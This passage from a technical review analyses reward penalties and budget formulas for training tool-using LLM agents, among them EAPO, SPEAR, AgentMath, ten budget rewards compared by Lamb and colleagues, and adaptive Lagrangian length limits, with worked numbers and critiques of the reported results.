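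*Learning When Not to Act* builds the same idea into a method called EAPO, for agents that can search and run Python code. Let $a$ be the share of attempts at a question that were correct, $c$ the number of calls in one attempt, and $c_{\min}$ the fewest calls in any correct attempt. EAPO multiplies the attempt's task reward by

$$(1 - a) + a\,e^{-\beta\,(c - c_{\min})}$$

An attempt that used no tools keeps its full reward. The researchers made 16 attempts per question and set $\beta$, the strength of the penalty, to 1. A correct mathematics answer, worth 1 before the penalty, then earns:

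| Correct attempts | No extra calls | One extra call | Two extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 16 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 12 of 16 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 16 of 16 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

A wrong answer earns 0 regardless of the resources used, so the penalty affects only correct answers. The penalty can never exceed the success rate $a$. On questions the agent has mastered, however, the first extra call removes 63% of the reward.

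EAPO runs at least two of the 16 attempts without tools to find out which questions need one. This gives training a direct comparison, but it also lets a lucky guess set the standard for the group. Suppose 14 attempts make one search each and all succeed, while one of the two attempts without tools guesses correctly and the other guesses wrong. The success rate is 15 in 16 and $c_{\min}$ is 0, so each successful search earns about 0.41, while the two guesses average 0.50. All 14 searches fall slightly below the group's mean of 0.42, so training discourages them even though they all succeeded. This may have been rare on the benchmarks in *Learning When Not to Act*, which mostly ask for names, facts and numbers that are hard to guess, but it would happen more often on yes-or-no questions.

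Multiplying the reward also has the wrong effect when the reward is negative. EAPO gives a badly formatted response a reward of −1, and the same multiplier moves that closer to zero. If 12 of 16 attempts are correct, a badly formatted response with three extra calls gets about −0.29, compared with −1 if it had made no extra calls.

### Penalties early in training

An agent often uses a tool badly at the start of training. Penalized calls then lower its reward without raising its success rate, so it may learn to drop the tool before it learns what the tool is good for. *Learning When Not to Act* raises this objection to OTC, an earlier method that Wang, Qian and colleagues proposed in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (2025). OTC's reward combines correctness with economy in tool calls, and Sun and colleagues took their measure of correct answers per search from it. *Learning When Not to Act*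 argues that a strong penalty from the first step leads to a policy that avoids tools instead of one that calls them when they are useful.

EAPO's penalty starts weak without any schedule, because $a$ is low when the model answers few questions correctly. In the sweep of $\beta$, different values gave similar performance for roughly the first 25 training steps, as expected if the penalty is weak early on. Liu, Cao and colleagues had to program a similar delay into their token penalty.

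Compared with GRPO, EAPO made 18% fewer tool calls with two Qwen2.5 models and 25% fewer with Llama3.1-8B. Average scores over nine benchmarks rose by 7% to 10% in relative terms. These results don't test the objection to OTC, because the comparison included neither OTC nor a variant that applied a strong uniform penalty from the start. Besides its penalty, EAPO differs from GRPO by forcing some attempts to run without tools and giving extra training weight to certain tokens.

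Removing only the reward shaping gives a cleaner measure of the penalty's effect. With the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's calls per question fell from 3.49 to 1.99 on HotpotQA, which also draws on several Wikipedia articles, while its score for overlap with the correct answer rose from 51.2 to 54.1. On the MATH benchmark, the penalty lowered calls only from 1.06 to 1.03 per problem, while accuracy rose from 87.6% to 90.0%.

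The savings came mostly from search questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the EAPO model made 1.01 tool calls per problem, against 1.08 under GRPO, even though the original Qwen model solved 90.2% of these problems without tools. The penalty was meant to be harshest on easy questions, but it barely reduced calls on these. This is weak support for the claim that the model learned when not to use tools, at least for the Python interpreter.

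### Paying for tool calls

Tool use can also collapse early in training even without a penalty. The Youtu-Agent Team (2025), in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, trained Qwen2.5-32B to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter and no reward for tool calls. The model's first programs often failed because they left out imports, used undefined variables or didn't print the result. The number of calls dropped quickly and the model went back to reasoning in text alone, a change that a penalty would have sped up.

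The team tried rewarding tool calls instead of penalizing them. A bonus with a constant weight taught the model to use the interpreter, but the number of calls kept growing. The model then ran out of context before it could submit an answer, and accuracy fell. The team's final method, SPEAR, fades the bonus out over 200 training steps, leaving only the other reward terms. The bonus also stops growing at ten calls. The trained Qwen2.5-32B averaged about seven turns of tool calls with a 32,000-token context, so the ten-call limit was close enough to its normal use to matter.

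The team recommends fading out the tool-use bonus over 100 to 200 steps, with more steps if the tool is hard to master and almost none if the model already uses it well. The right bonus therefore depends on how well the model uses the tool at the start of training, and a developer who copies a setting from a weaker model may teach a stronger one to make unnecessary calls.

In *AgentMath*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025) kept the bonus for tool use throughout training, but gave it only for correct answers. A correct answer receives a reward of 1. If the agent also ran code, it receives a bonus of 0.1 plus 0.01 per call, up to a cap of 1. Luo and colleagues call this a reward for efficiency, although it increases with each additional call. They chose 0.01 because some attempts made more than 64 calls, and a larger bonus per call would have inflated the reward.

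The cap does little to prevent pointless calls, because the bonus reaches it only at 90 calls and the agent averaged about 30. At 30 calls, the reward for a correct answer is 1.4, and one more call adds 0.01. Another call therefore raises the expected reward even if it lowers the chance of a correct answer by up to about 0.7% of its current value. Two other measures do more to restrain the agent. A hard limit ended attempts after 48 calls, later 72 and then 96, and the demonstrations used before reinforcement learning left out code of five lines or fewer, which mostly did easy calculations.

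Luo and colleagues tested the bonus in short runs of 100 steps. The figures are averages over the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students.

| Payment for running code | Accuracy | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 5.7 |
| On all answers | 61.4% | 6.2 |
| On correct answers only | 62.6% | 6.3 |

Gating added 1.2 points and barely changed the number of calls. The two competitions have 60 problems in total, so the choice of problems or chance in training could easily produce a gap of that size.

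### Which settings the experiments compared

| Method | Setting chosen | Alternatives tried |
|---|---|---|
| *Synthesize and Reward* | Weight 0.15, allowance 50% above the reference | No penalty; no slack |
| *One Policy, Any Budget* | Weight scaled by success rate | Fixed at zero, half and maximum |
| *Learning When Not to Act* | $\beta = 1$ | A range of $\beta$, including 0 |
| *AgentMath* | 0.1 plus 0.01 per call | No payment; 0.2 for using code, 0.02 per call |
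| *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* | Payment that fades over 200 steps | No payment; constant payment; other fade lengths |

Abdelaziz and colleagues tried removing their penalty and changing its allowance, but they used a weight of 0.15 in every run that had a penalty, so their results don't show whether 0.15 is better than 0.05 or 0.5. Luo and colleagues searched over weights, but their best setting combined the smallest positive values they tried, so even smaller ones might do better. They also chose that setting on the same two competitions they used to report their main results, which tends to make it look better than it is.

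These developers justify their numbers by accuracy and stable training, not by the price of a call. A developer who pays for each search could instead set $\lambda$ from the search engine's fee and the value of a correct answer, and accept some lost accuracy where the savings justify it. A weight that maximizes accuracy on a benchmark works more as a training aid, and may not be right for a deployment where searches are expensive or one where they are free.

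## Compute budgets: ten reward formulas compared

Developers can often set a token budget for an agent even when they don't know how much a token is worth. The reward then needs a rule for rollouts that exceed the budget, and this rule replaces the penalty weight. Lamb and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, trained agents under ten such rules while keeping the rest of the training nearly identical. They compared these agents with one trained on task success alone, which used about the same number of tokens whatever its stated budget.

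### How the comparison worked

The agents were two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, working in two simulated environments. In AppWorld, the agent does everyday digital tasks by writing Python code that calls simulated apps, such as music and payment services. BabyAI is a grid of rooms described in text, where the agent finds objects, carries them and opens doors. The AppWorld budgets limited steps, tokens or API calls (requests from the agent's code to an app), and the BabyAI budgets limited turns. Each model was trained for one environment and one resource, but with six different budgets, drawn at random. The prompt again showed the total and remaining budget.

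For AppWorld, Lamb and colleagues set budgets ranging from the 1st to the 90th percentile of the resources used by the agent trained on success alone. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the step budgets were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29. The success-only agent would stay within the tightest budget in about 1% of attempts and the loosest in about 90%.

Training used Dr. GRPO, in which a larger penalty still produces a larger update. The eight rollouts in each group shared a task and a budget.

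The study's main measure is within-budget success, the share of rollouts that complete the task without exceeding the budget. Compliance is the share that end within the budget when nothing cuts them off, whether or not they succeed. Before this training, the larger model succeeded within a 36-step budget on only 37% of rollouts, and the smaller one on 19%. Training on task success alone raised within-budget success but left compliance weak. The better budget-dependent rewards scored higher on both measures, although some of the ten did worse than task success alone in some settings.

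### The ten formulas

Let $S$ be 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, and let $u$ be the resource cost divided by the budget, so that $u = 1.2$ means 20% over. The overspend is $o = \max(0, u - 1)$. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ is the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

| Name | Reward |
|---|---|
| Trunc | $S$, with the rollout stopped before it exceeds the budget |
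| Gate | $S$ within budget, 0 over budget |
| Gate-Neg | $S$ within budget, −1 over budget |
| Linear-Cost | $S - \min(1, u/2)$ |
| Sigmoid | $S - \sigma(2(u - 1))$ |
| Sigmoid-Gate | $S + 1 - 2\sigma(2o)$ |
| Linear-Mag | $S - \tfrac{1}{2}\min(1, o)$ |
| Exp-Mag | $S\,e^{-2o}$ |
| Rate | $S$ within budget, $S - \Lambda$ over budget |
| Dual | $S$ within budget, $S - \tfrac{1}{2}\min(1, o) - \Lambda$ over budget |

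In Rate and Dual, training raises the penalty weight $\Lambda$ while more than 5% of the agent's rollouts at a given budget exceed that budget, and lowers it otherwise. $\Lambda$ can reach 1 in Rate and 0.5 in Dual. Lamb and colleagues took some of the other formulas from existing models, including Gate-Neg from Kimi K3 and Linear-Cost from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Up to twice the budget $B$, Linear-Cost is the usual linear penalty with a weight of $1/(2B)$. Each step adds 0.05 to the penalty under a budget of 10 steps and about 0.017 under a budget of 29. Linear-Mag uses the same rate but penalizes only steps beyond the budget. Sigmoid also penalizes steps from the start, but at a varying rate. Its penalty is about 0.12 for a rollout that has used almost nothing, 0.50 at the budget and 0.88 at twice the budget.

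Linear-Mag adapts a penalty from *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training models on competition mathematics. By default, that system gave a bad score to any response that hit the length limit, even if the reasoning was sound. *DAPO* introduced a more gradual penalty. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens lost nothing, and longer ones lost steadily more, up to 1 at 20,480 tokens, where generation stopped. Adding this penalty to a partly improved version of the system raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 38 to 41.

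Lamb and colleagues halved the ramp's height, because *DAPO* scores answers +1 or −1 while their tasks give a reward of 1 or 0. They also stretched it to run from the budget to twice the budget, whereas the original ended 25% past its starting point. A success 20% past the starting point earns 0.90 under Linear-Mag, but would earn 0.60 under the original ramp put on the same scale.

### Late success and timely failure

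The formulas differ most on whether an agent should exceed its budget to finish a task. Suppose an agent has used its entire budget and the service it is repairing still crashes. It can stop and fail, or use another 20% of its budget to attempt one more repair. The last column below gives, for each formula, the chance of success at which the extra attempt becomes worthwhile.

| Reward | Success at 1.2 times the budget | Failure at the budget | Late success ranks | Chance needed to go on |
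|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | 0 (cut off) | 0 | Equal | Cannot go on |
| Gate | 0 | 0 | Equal | Makes no difference |
| Gate-Neg | −1 | 0 | Below | Never worthwhile |
| Linear-Cost | 0.40 | −0.50 | Above | 10% |
| Sigmoid | 0.40 | −0.50 | Above | 10% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 0.80 | 0 | Above | 20% |
| Linear-Mag | 0.90 | 0 | Above | 10% |
| Exp-Mag | 0.67 | 0 | Above | Any chance |
| Rate | 0 to 1 | 0 | Above, or equal at $\Lambda = 1$ | $\Lambda$ |
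| Dual | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0 | Above | 10% plus $\Lambda$ |

Only Gate-Neg ranks an over-budget success below a within-budget failure. Exp-Mag is a success-gated penalty, so it charges failures nothing.

The ranking affects which behavior training reinforces. Take four rollouts on one task, two within the budget and two at 1.2 times the budget, with one success and one failure in each pair. Dr. GRPO gives them these advantages:

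| Rollout | Gate | Gate-Neg | Sigmoid-Gate | Linear-Mag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success within budget | +0.75 | +1.25 | +0.60 | +0.55 |
| Success over budget | −0.25 | −0.75 | +0.40 | +0.45 |
| Failure within budget | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| Failure over budget | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.60 | −0.55 |

Gate-Neg makes the timely failure more likely because that failure scored above the group's average. Linear-Mag reinforces the late success almost as strongly as the timely one.

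If deployed agents always stop at the limit, a late success is worth nothing to the user, and Gate gives it a reward of 0. But rewarding late successes can help while the agent is still learning. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group exceed a ten-step budget, and two of them solve the task. All eight earn 0 under Gate and −1 under Gate-Neg, so the agent learns nothing from the group under either formula. Sigmoid-Gate would reinforce the two solutions, and the shorter one more strongly.

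### Which rewards did best

Lamb and colleagues compared the ten rewards across eight settings, with four combinations of environment and resource at each of two model sizes. At every budget, they found the reward with the highest within-budget success and measured how far each of the others fell short. A reward's mean regret is its average shortfall in percentage points. The table also shows how often each reward was the best and how often it came within two points of the best.

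| Reward | Mean regret | Within two points of best | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 38.8% | 10.8% |
| Gate | 3.33 | 39.8% | 12.4% |
| Linear-Cost | 3.75 | 39.3% | 11.6% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 36.9% | 20.1% |
| Sigmoid | 4.31 | 39.2% | 14.0% |
| Exp-Mag | 4.32 | 22.9% | 7.8% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 26.0% | 16.1% |
| Rate | 7.46 | 26.0% | 3.1% |
| Trunc | 7.56 | 20.5% | 6.6% |
| Linear-Mag | 14.01 | 6.5% | 3.1% |

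The order of the top six is probably not reliable, because most of these results come from a single training run per reward and setting. When Lamb and colleagues repeated two of the rewards with new random seeds in one setting, the three Sigmoid-Gate runs differed by a few points and the three Linear-Mag runs by about ten at intermediate budgets. If a typical reward varies by three points in each setting, its mean regret over eight settings is still uncertain by about one point, and only 1.4 points separate Dual from Exp-Mag. The "best" column is even less reliable, since each AppWorld score is based on 672 rollouts and has a sampling error of up to two points.

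Linear-Mag's poor result is harder to attribute to chance, and comparing it with similar formulas suggests a cause. Between one and two times the budget, Linear-Cost and Linear-Mag both subtract another 0.05 for each additional 10% of the budget used. But Linear-Cost also penalizes use within the budget, and its mean regret is about ten points lower than Linear-Mag's. Dual adds a separate penalty for exceeding the budget to Linear-Mag's gradual one, and its mean regret is about eleven points lower than Linear-Mag's. The gradual penalty therefore seems too weak by itself, and either addition appears to fix this.

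Lamb and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that early penalties do not necessarily improve within-budget success. That is true when the alternative is Gate or Dual, whose rewards already drop sharply at the limit. The comparison with Linear-Mag suggests that early penalties help when there is no such drop.

The result is also weak evidence against the original *DAPO* ramp, which rises four times as fast relative to its starting point. That ramp was meant to stabilize training near a single generous limit, not to teach one model to follow six budgets. Lamb and colleagues set the height of their version by matching reward scales and did not tune it.

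Dual's advantage over Rate may come from groups in which every rollout exceeds the budget, which are likely early in training when budgets are tight. Rate subtracts the same penalty from each rollout in such a group, so the penalty cancels when Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean. If the rollouts also all fail the task, the group contributes nothing to training under Rate. Dual can still give a higher reward to a rollout that ran 10% over budget than to one that ran 60% over.

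### Letting rollouts run over

Gate and Trunc both give a reward of 1 for a success within budget and 0 for everything else, yet Gate's mean regret was less than half of Trunc's. Trunc stops each training rollout at the limit, so the agent always stays within budget during training, even if it hasn't learned to stop by itself. Gate lets the rollout continue past the limit. If another rollout in the group succeeded within budget, the over-budget rollout gets a negative advantage, and training discourages all its actions, including those after the limit.

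Gate presumably benefits from the extra negative examples rather than from learning from late solutions, because a late success and a late failure both earn 0. These examples take extra computing time, since they include steps beyond the budget, which Trunc never has to generate.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, defend truncation, which gives zero reward to any response over a fixed length. They blame the accuracy losses of earlier attempts on the training algorithm. When they trained reasoning models on mathematics with this reward, all 16 responses to nearly half of the problems initially received zero, mostly because they were all too long. GRPO's division by the spread of rewards also made the updates unreliable. After they changed this normalization, loosened a limit on how fast unlikely words can gain probability, and replaced problems where all responses scored alike, they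 cut response length by over 70% without losing accuracy. With those changes, more elaborate length penalties no longer improved the best available combinations of accuracy and length.

The two studies are compatible. Lamb and colleagues held the algorithm fixed and varied the reward, so their results cannot show whether Trunc would have done well with a better algorithm. They had already removed the division by the group's spread, so that flaw is unlikely to explain Trunc's deficit, but they had not loosened the limit on unlikely words. The tasks also differ, because truncating a mathematics answer ends one response, while truncating an agent ends a sequence of actions whose consequences it must observe before continuing.

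A developer can also enforce a limit during training without ending the rollout. Sun and colleagues blocked further searches once their agent had used its allowance but still let it reason and answer. An agent that had already found enough information could still earn the full reward for a correct answer. This works for searches because the agent can answer without another one, but it would not work for steps because answering takes a step.

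### Success against compliance

Gate-Neg generally had the highest compliance, but its mean regret was nearly three points above Gate's. An agent near its limit faces a choice that helps explain the difference. Suppose it has one more idea for fixing the service. With probability $s$ the idea works in time, and otherwise it takes the agent over budget. Under Gate, trying has an expected reward of $s$ and stopping earns 0, so the agent should always try. Under Gate-Neg, trying has an expected reward of

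$$s - (1 - s) = 2s - 1$$

so the agent should try only if the chance is above one half. An agent that gives up on every idea with a 40% chance complies more often and solves fewer tasks. Lamb and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the strong penalty makes the agent hesitate near the limit, but they did not test it separately. Gate-Neg was the best reward at 16.1% of budgets, more often than Gate, so the hesitation must be costly at some budgets and harmless at others.

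The right choice of reward depends on whether other software will stop the agent at the budget limit after training. If so, Gate or Dual is more sensible, because the worst outcome of trying is a failure, and not trying would also fail. If nothing will stop the agent, each overrun costs money, and the caution that Gate-Neg trains may be worth some lost successes.

*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a controller that manages how much a model reasons before answering. The paper warns that penalizing only overuse of the budget teaches the controller to stop on questions it has not solved, so its reward also penalizes wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused. Neither penalty applies within 10% of the budget, and correct answers are not penalized for coming in under it.

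None of the ten formulas penalizes unspent budget. With such a penalty, the best policy on a question the model cannot solve would be to use roughly the whole budget and then fail. That may be acceptable when the budget is a few hundred tokens of reasoning, but for an agent with a large allowance of paid searches, the penalty would reward waste on the tasks where stopping early would save the most.

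### Where the penalty stops rising

Several of the penalties have a maximum, and once the agent reaches it, using more resources doesn't reduce the reward further. Suppose the agent has a budget of 10 calls to repair the service. Under Linear-Mag, a repair that takes 20 calls earns 0.50, and so does the 40-call reinstallation. Under Linear-Cost, both earn 0. An agent that has made 20 calls without success should therefore keep going as long as it has any chance of finishing.

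Linear-Mag's ramp has a maximum so that a late success never scores below a timely failure. If the ramp continued to rise, the forty-call repair would earn −0.50, and the agent would do better by giving up within the budget. Lamb and colleagues limited the learned prices in Rate and Dual for the same reason. But if the agent still overspends on more than 5% of rollouts when the price reaches its maximum, training cannot raise the penalty further.

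| Reward | Where further spending becomes free |
|---|---|
| Rate | As soon as the agent exceeds the budget |
| Linear-Mag, Linear-Cost, Dual | At twice the budget |
| Sigmoid, Sigmoid-Gate | Never completely, but nearly so by three times the budget |
| Exp-Mag | At once, if the agent is going to fail |

Sigmoid-Gate's penalty is smooth but flattens quickly. It rises by 0.76 as compute use goes from one to two times the budget, by 0.20 from two to three times, and by 0.03 from three to four times.

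Under Gate and Gate-Neg, the reward is fixed once the agent exceeds its budget, so the size of the overrun does not affect it. Even so, rollouts that exceeded the budget under these two rewards generally did so by comparatively little in the experiments. Dr. GRPO may be part of the reason, because without GRPO's averaging over length, a long overrun with a negative advantage is discouraged more in total than a short one.

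Under step budgets, the agents had little opportunity to exploit the cap on the penalty. AppWorld rollouts with the larger model ended after 40 turns, so an agent with a budget of 22, 25 or 29 steps could never reach twice its budget, where the penalty stops growing. This flat part of the penalty would probably matter more than it did here if a developer used Linear-Mag or Linear-Cost with small budgets and very long rollouts.

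### Unseen budgets and unfamiliar tasks

On AppWorld, the better agents also stayed within budget and completed tasks when given budgets between the six used in training, which suggests they had not merely memorized those six. For steps and API calls, this held for budgets outside the training range too, from as few as 4 steps to as many as 36. Lamb and colleagues did not test token budgets outside the training range or any unseen BabyAI budgets.

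Agents with step or token budgets generally used more of that resource when the prompt allowed more and when the task was harder. For agents with API-call budgets, the number of calls depended strongly on task difficulty but only slightly on the stated allowance. These agents seem to have made calls according to need, but the budget penalty may not have taught them to do so, because the agent trained on success alone also used more resources on harder tasks.

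The better agents kept their advantage on a harder AppWorld test set with unfamiliar apps. Lamb and colleagues also ran the step-budget agents, without retraining, on ASTRA, a personal-assistant benchmark with 3,116 scenarios involving email, calendars, messages and contacts. This benchmark is unrelated to the ASTRA project that generates training environments. The budgets ran from 2 to 14 steps, so most were tighter than any in training. The better budget-trained agents again generally succeeded within budget and complied more often than the original models or those trained on success alone, and Gate-Neg stayed among the most compliant.

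This is good evidence that the agents learned something general about step budgets, but part of the setting stayed the same. Lamb and colleagues rebuilt ASTRA's interface so that the agent still worked by writing Python, and they reused AppWorld's budget instructions, which told the agent how many steps it had and how to save them. Because no experiment removed the advice on saving steps, the gains can only be attributed to the training and the prompt together.

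The ranking of rewards may not carry over to other training set-ups. Before each update, Lamb and colleagues discarded enough rollout segments with negative advantages to keep them to at most a quarter of the batch. Penalties act largely through negative advantages, so keeping all of these segments might favor milder formulas. The runs were also short, at 120 updates for the larger model. In the repeated runs, continuing to 200 updates raised within-budget success at many budgets. Sigmoid-Gate still generally beat Linear-Mag at tight and intermediate budgets, but their scores came closer together at the loosest.

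All of these agents managed one resource at a time in a simulated environment, under a budget that did not change during the task. A step budget alone gives an agent no incentive to save tokens, and the step-budget experiments did not count reasoning tokens. A developer who pays for several resources would need one combined penalty or a separate penalty for each, and Lamb and colleagues tested neither. No reward produced perfect compliance at every budget, so a developer with a strict limit still needs software outside the model to enforce it.

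## Weights that adjust during training

In two of the ten rewards, Rate and Dual, training sets part of the penalty. The developer chooses a limit on resource use, and training raises the penalty weight while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it while the agent stays below it. This suits a developer who knows how much an agent may use but not how much success a token or a call is worth. The token penalty of Liu, Cao and colleagues also changed during training, but once positive, it grew with every step regardless of how short the responses had become.

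### From a limit to a weight

Researchers call the underlying problem a constrained Markov decision process. It is a sequence of decisions with a reward to maximize and a separate cost whose expected total must stay within a limit $B$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[V S] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le B$$

A reward function scores one rollout at a time, while this limit concerns an average over many. The Lagrangian connects the two by turning the limit into a penalty:

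$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[V S] - \lambda \left( \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{B} - 1 \right)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is now a Lagrange multiplier. Since the formula divides cost by $B$, each unit of the resource used reduces the agent's reward by $\lambda / B$.

Training alternates between two updates. One holds $\lambda$ still and improves the policy, which at that moment faces an ordinary linear penalty. The other holds the policy still and moves the multiplier according to the average cost $\bar{C}$ of the latest batch of rollouts:

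$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta \left( \frac{\bar{C}}{B} - 1 \right) \right)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how quickly $\lambda$ moves. Suppose the agent repairing the web service may use 10 calls on average, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ starts at zero. Four updates might go as follows:

| Update | Average calls | Relative to the limit | New λ | New penalty per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
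| 1 | 16 | 60% over | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 14 | 40% over | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 11 | 10% over | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 8 | 20% under | 0.09 | 0.009 |

The multiplier stops moving only when the average equals the limit, or when the agent stays below the limit with no penalty at all.

### When the reward changes scale

Suppose the developer multiplies the reward for success by $k$. The Lagrangian then equals

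$$k \left[ \mathbb{E}[V S] - \frac{\lambda}{k} \left( \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{B} - 1 \right) \right]$$

so a multiplier $k$ times as large now produces the same policy as before. A fixed weight would lose force, but the multiplier rises until the average is back at the limit. The earlier accuracy curve, which climbs to 80% at 4,000 tokens, shows the difference for a limit of 3,000 tokens:

| Reward for success | Tokens used at a fixed weight of 0.0001 | Weight per token that holds 3,000 |
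|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 3,500 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 3,900 | 0.001 |

This result concerns the best policy, and the experiments below did not test it by rescaling the reward. In practice, with the same step size, the multiplier needs roughly ten times as many updates to reach a value ten times as high. If the developer has capped the multiplier, the cap also has to grow with the reward. Rate caps its penalty for exceeding the budget at 1, the same as its reward for success, so an agent facing that maximum penalty gains nothing by exceeding the budget. If success earned 10 and the cap stayed at 1, exceeding the budget would be worthwhile whenever the agent had more than a 10% chance of success.

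### Limits on response length

The best evidence on this method comes from mathematics problems, where the resource is the length of one response. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first tried the standard version, with a linear penalty, and found it unstable. A linear penalty rewards every token saved, even in a response far below the limit. When they trained a small Qwen mathematics model with a limit of 550 tokens, average response length fell below 10 tokens and accuracy fell from 40% to 8%. The model later recovered because the penalty's weight drops when responses are short.

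Their remedy was to penalize only the tokens beyond the limit:

$$R = S - \lambda \max\left(0,\; \frac{L}{B} - 1\right)$$

where $L$ is the length of the response. The multiplier update still uses the plain average, so short responses still offset long ones there.

*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same one-sided penalty but scores answers +1 or −1 and clips the total to that range. A wrong answer already scores −1, so the penalty cannot lower it further. Clipping therefore makes the penalty success-gated, although Li and colleagues introduce clipping as protection against extreme rewards. It also lets long correct answers tie with wrong ones. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a correct answer five times the target length scores −1.

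Liu and colleagues trained two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters each and tested them on four mathematics benchmarks. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR-1.5B went from 5,176 to 2,462 tokens per response, and its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B went from 9,940 to 2,914 tokens per response, and its accuracy fell from 46.7% to 44.6%.

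*LACONIC* describes these results in its summary as preserving or improving accuracy, which is true relative to ordinary GRPO training (48.4% and 44.5%) but not relative to the models before training. GRPO is also the fairer baseline for length, because every training run cut responses off at about 4,000 tokens, and this alone taught the GRPO models to write 33% and 51% less. With the adaptive penalty, responses were 29% and 40% shorter than the GRPO models' responses. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the penalty cut token use by 46% relative to GRPO, with a 2.8-point loss of accuracy.

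Li and colleagues report an average reduction of 60% in output length across tasks, but that figure fits only the smaller of their two models. With a target of 4,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's output on four sets of competition problems was 62.7% shorter, and its accuracy rose by 0.8 points. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's output was 26.2% shorter with a target of 12,000 tokens, and its accuracy fell by 1.0 point. With a target of 8,000, its output was 38.4% shorter and its accuracy fell by 5.5 points. LASER-DE, an earlier length-based reward, shortened the smaller model's output less than the adaptive weight did (53.2%) but raised its accuracy more (1.5 points).

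### Against a constant weight

Both studies also trained with the multiplier held constant. In the table, the DeepScaleR rows come from Liu and colleagues and the rest from Li and colleagues. The two groups used different benchmarks.

| Model and limit | Weight | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, 1,000 tokens | 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| | 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| | 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
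| | Adaptive | 47.1% | 1,643 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | 0.1 | 31.5% | 6,635 |
| | Adaptive | 33.9% | 5,873 |
| Qwen3-4B, 12,000 tokens | 0.2 | 73.5% | 15,953 |
| | Adaptive | 74.6% | 14,428 |
| Qwen3-4B, 8,000 tokens | 0.2 | 69.9% | 12,072 |
| | Adaptive | 70.1% | 12,042 |

The comparison at 0.05 is the most striking, since the adaptive weight gave 5.5 points more accuracy at nearly the same length. It is also a little puzzling, because in theory the final policy should be the best one for the final weight, and training with a constant weight at that value should produce the same policy. Liu and colleagues tested no constant weights between 0.01 and 0.05, so a good one may lie in that range.

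The way the weight changes during training could also affect the result. In the 1.5-billion-parameter run by Li and colleagues, the multiplier had fallen almost to zero by about step 450, so the model trained first under pressure to be brief and then mostly for accuracy, a sequence that no constant weight can reproduce. But Li and colleagues tried only one constant weight for each target, and on Qwen3-4B with the 8,000-token target, the constant and adjustable weights performed nearly equally.

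Results on general-knowledge questions are also mixed. With the 12,000-token target, the constant weight raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 1.3 points and cut tokens by 16.9%, while the adaptive weight raised accuracy by 0.5 points and cut tokens by 19.8%. In their discussion, Li and colleagues attribute the constant weight's figures to the adaptive weight.

There is good evidence that adapting the weight can produce a workable penalty without a search over constant weights, but much weaker evidence that the result performs better than a well-chosen constant.

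### What an average limit allows

Liu and colleagues chose an average limit so that the model could use more tokens on hard problems. DeepScaleR-1.5B, trained to average 2,000 tokens, used 1,556 per response on the MATH benchmark and 3,976 on the harder AIME competition. An average limit suits a developer who pays a monthly bill for tokens, because the bill depends on the total.

A limit on average use can also permit frequent overruns. An agent limited to an average of 10 calls could use 5 calls on 80% of tasks and 30 on the rest. If it then used slightly fewer calls on the 5-call tasks, the multiplier would gradually fall to zero, and the 30-call rollouts would carry no penalty. Savings on other users' tasks don't help a user who has asked the agent to stay within 10 calls. Averaging is even less suitable for access rights, because avoiding administrator rights on a hundred harmless tasks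 does not make up for one dangerous use of them.

The average also depends on the mix of tasks in training. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained to a limit of 1,500 tokens but averaged 2,914 on the test benchmarks, which contained a different mix of problems and allowed responses of up to 32,000 tokens.

Lamb and colleagues avoid some of this by giving each budget its own constraint. For every budget $b$ used in training, the share of rollouts that exceed it may be at most $\delta$:

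$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[S] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(C > b \mid \text{budget } b) \le \delta \;\; \text{for every } b$$

Each constraint has its own multiplier $\lambda_b$, which adds a penalty of $\lambda_b \, P(C > b \mid \text{budget } b)$ to the Lagrangian. To turn that into a reward for single rollouts, Lamb and colleagues had to account for how often training draws each budget. If a budget appears with probability $p(b)$, the price of exceeding it in any one rollout has to be

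$$\Lambda_b = \frac{\lambda_b}{p(b)}$$

With six equally likely budgets, the penalty is six times the multiplier, because each budget accounts for a sixth of the rollouts. This derivation gives the Rate reward. The derivation of Dual is the same, except that it starts by subtracting Linear-Mag's gradual penalty from the objective. In Dual, $\Lambda_b$ responds to how often the agent overspends, and the gradual penalty responds to how much it overspends.

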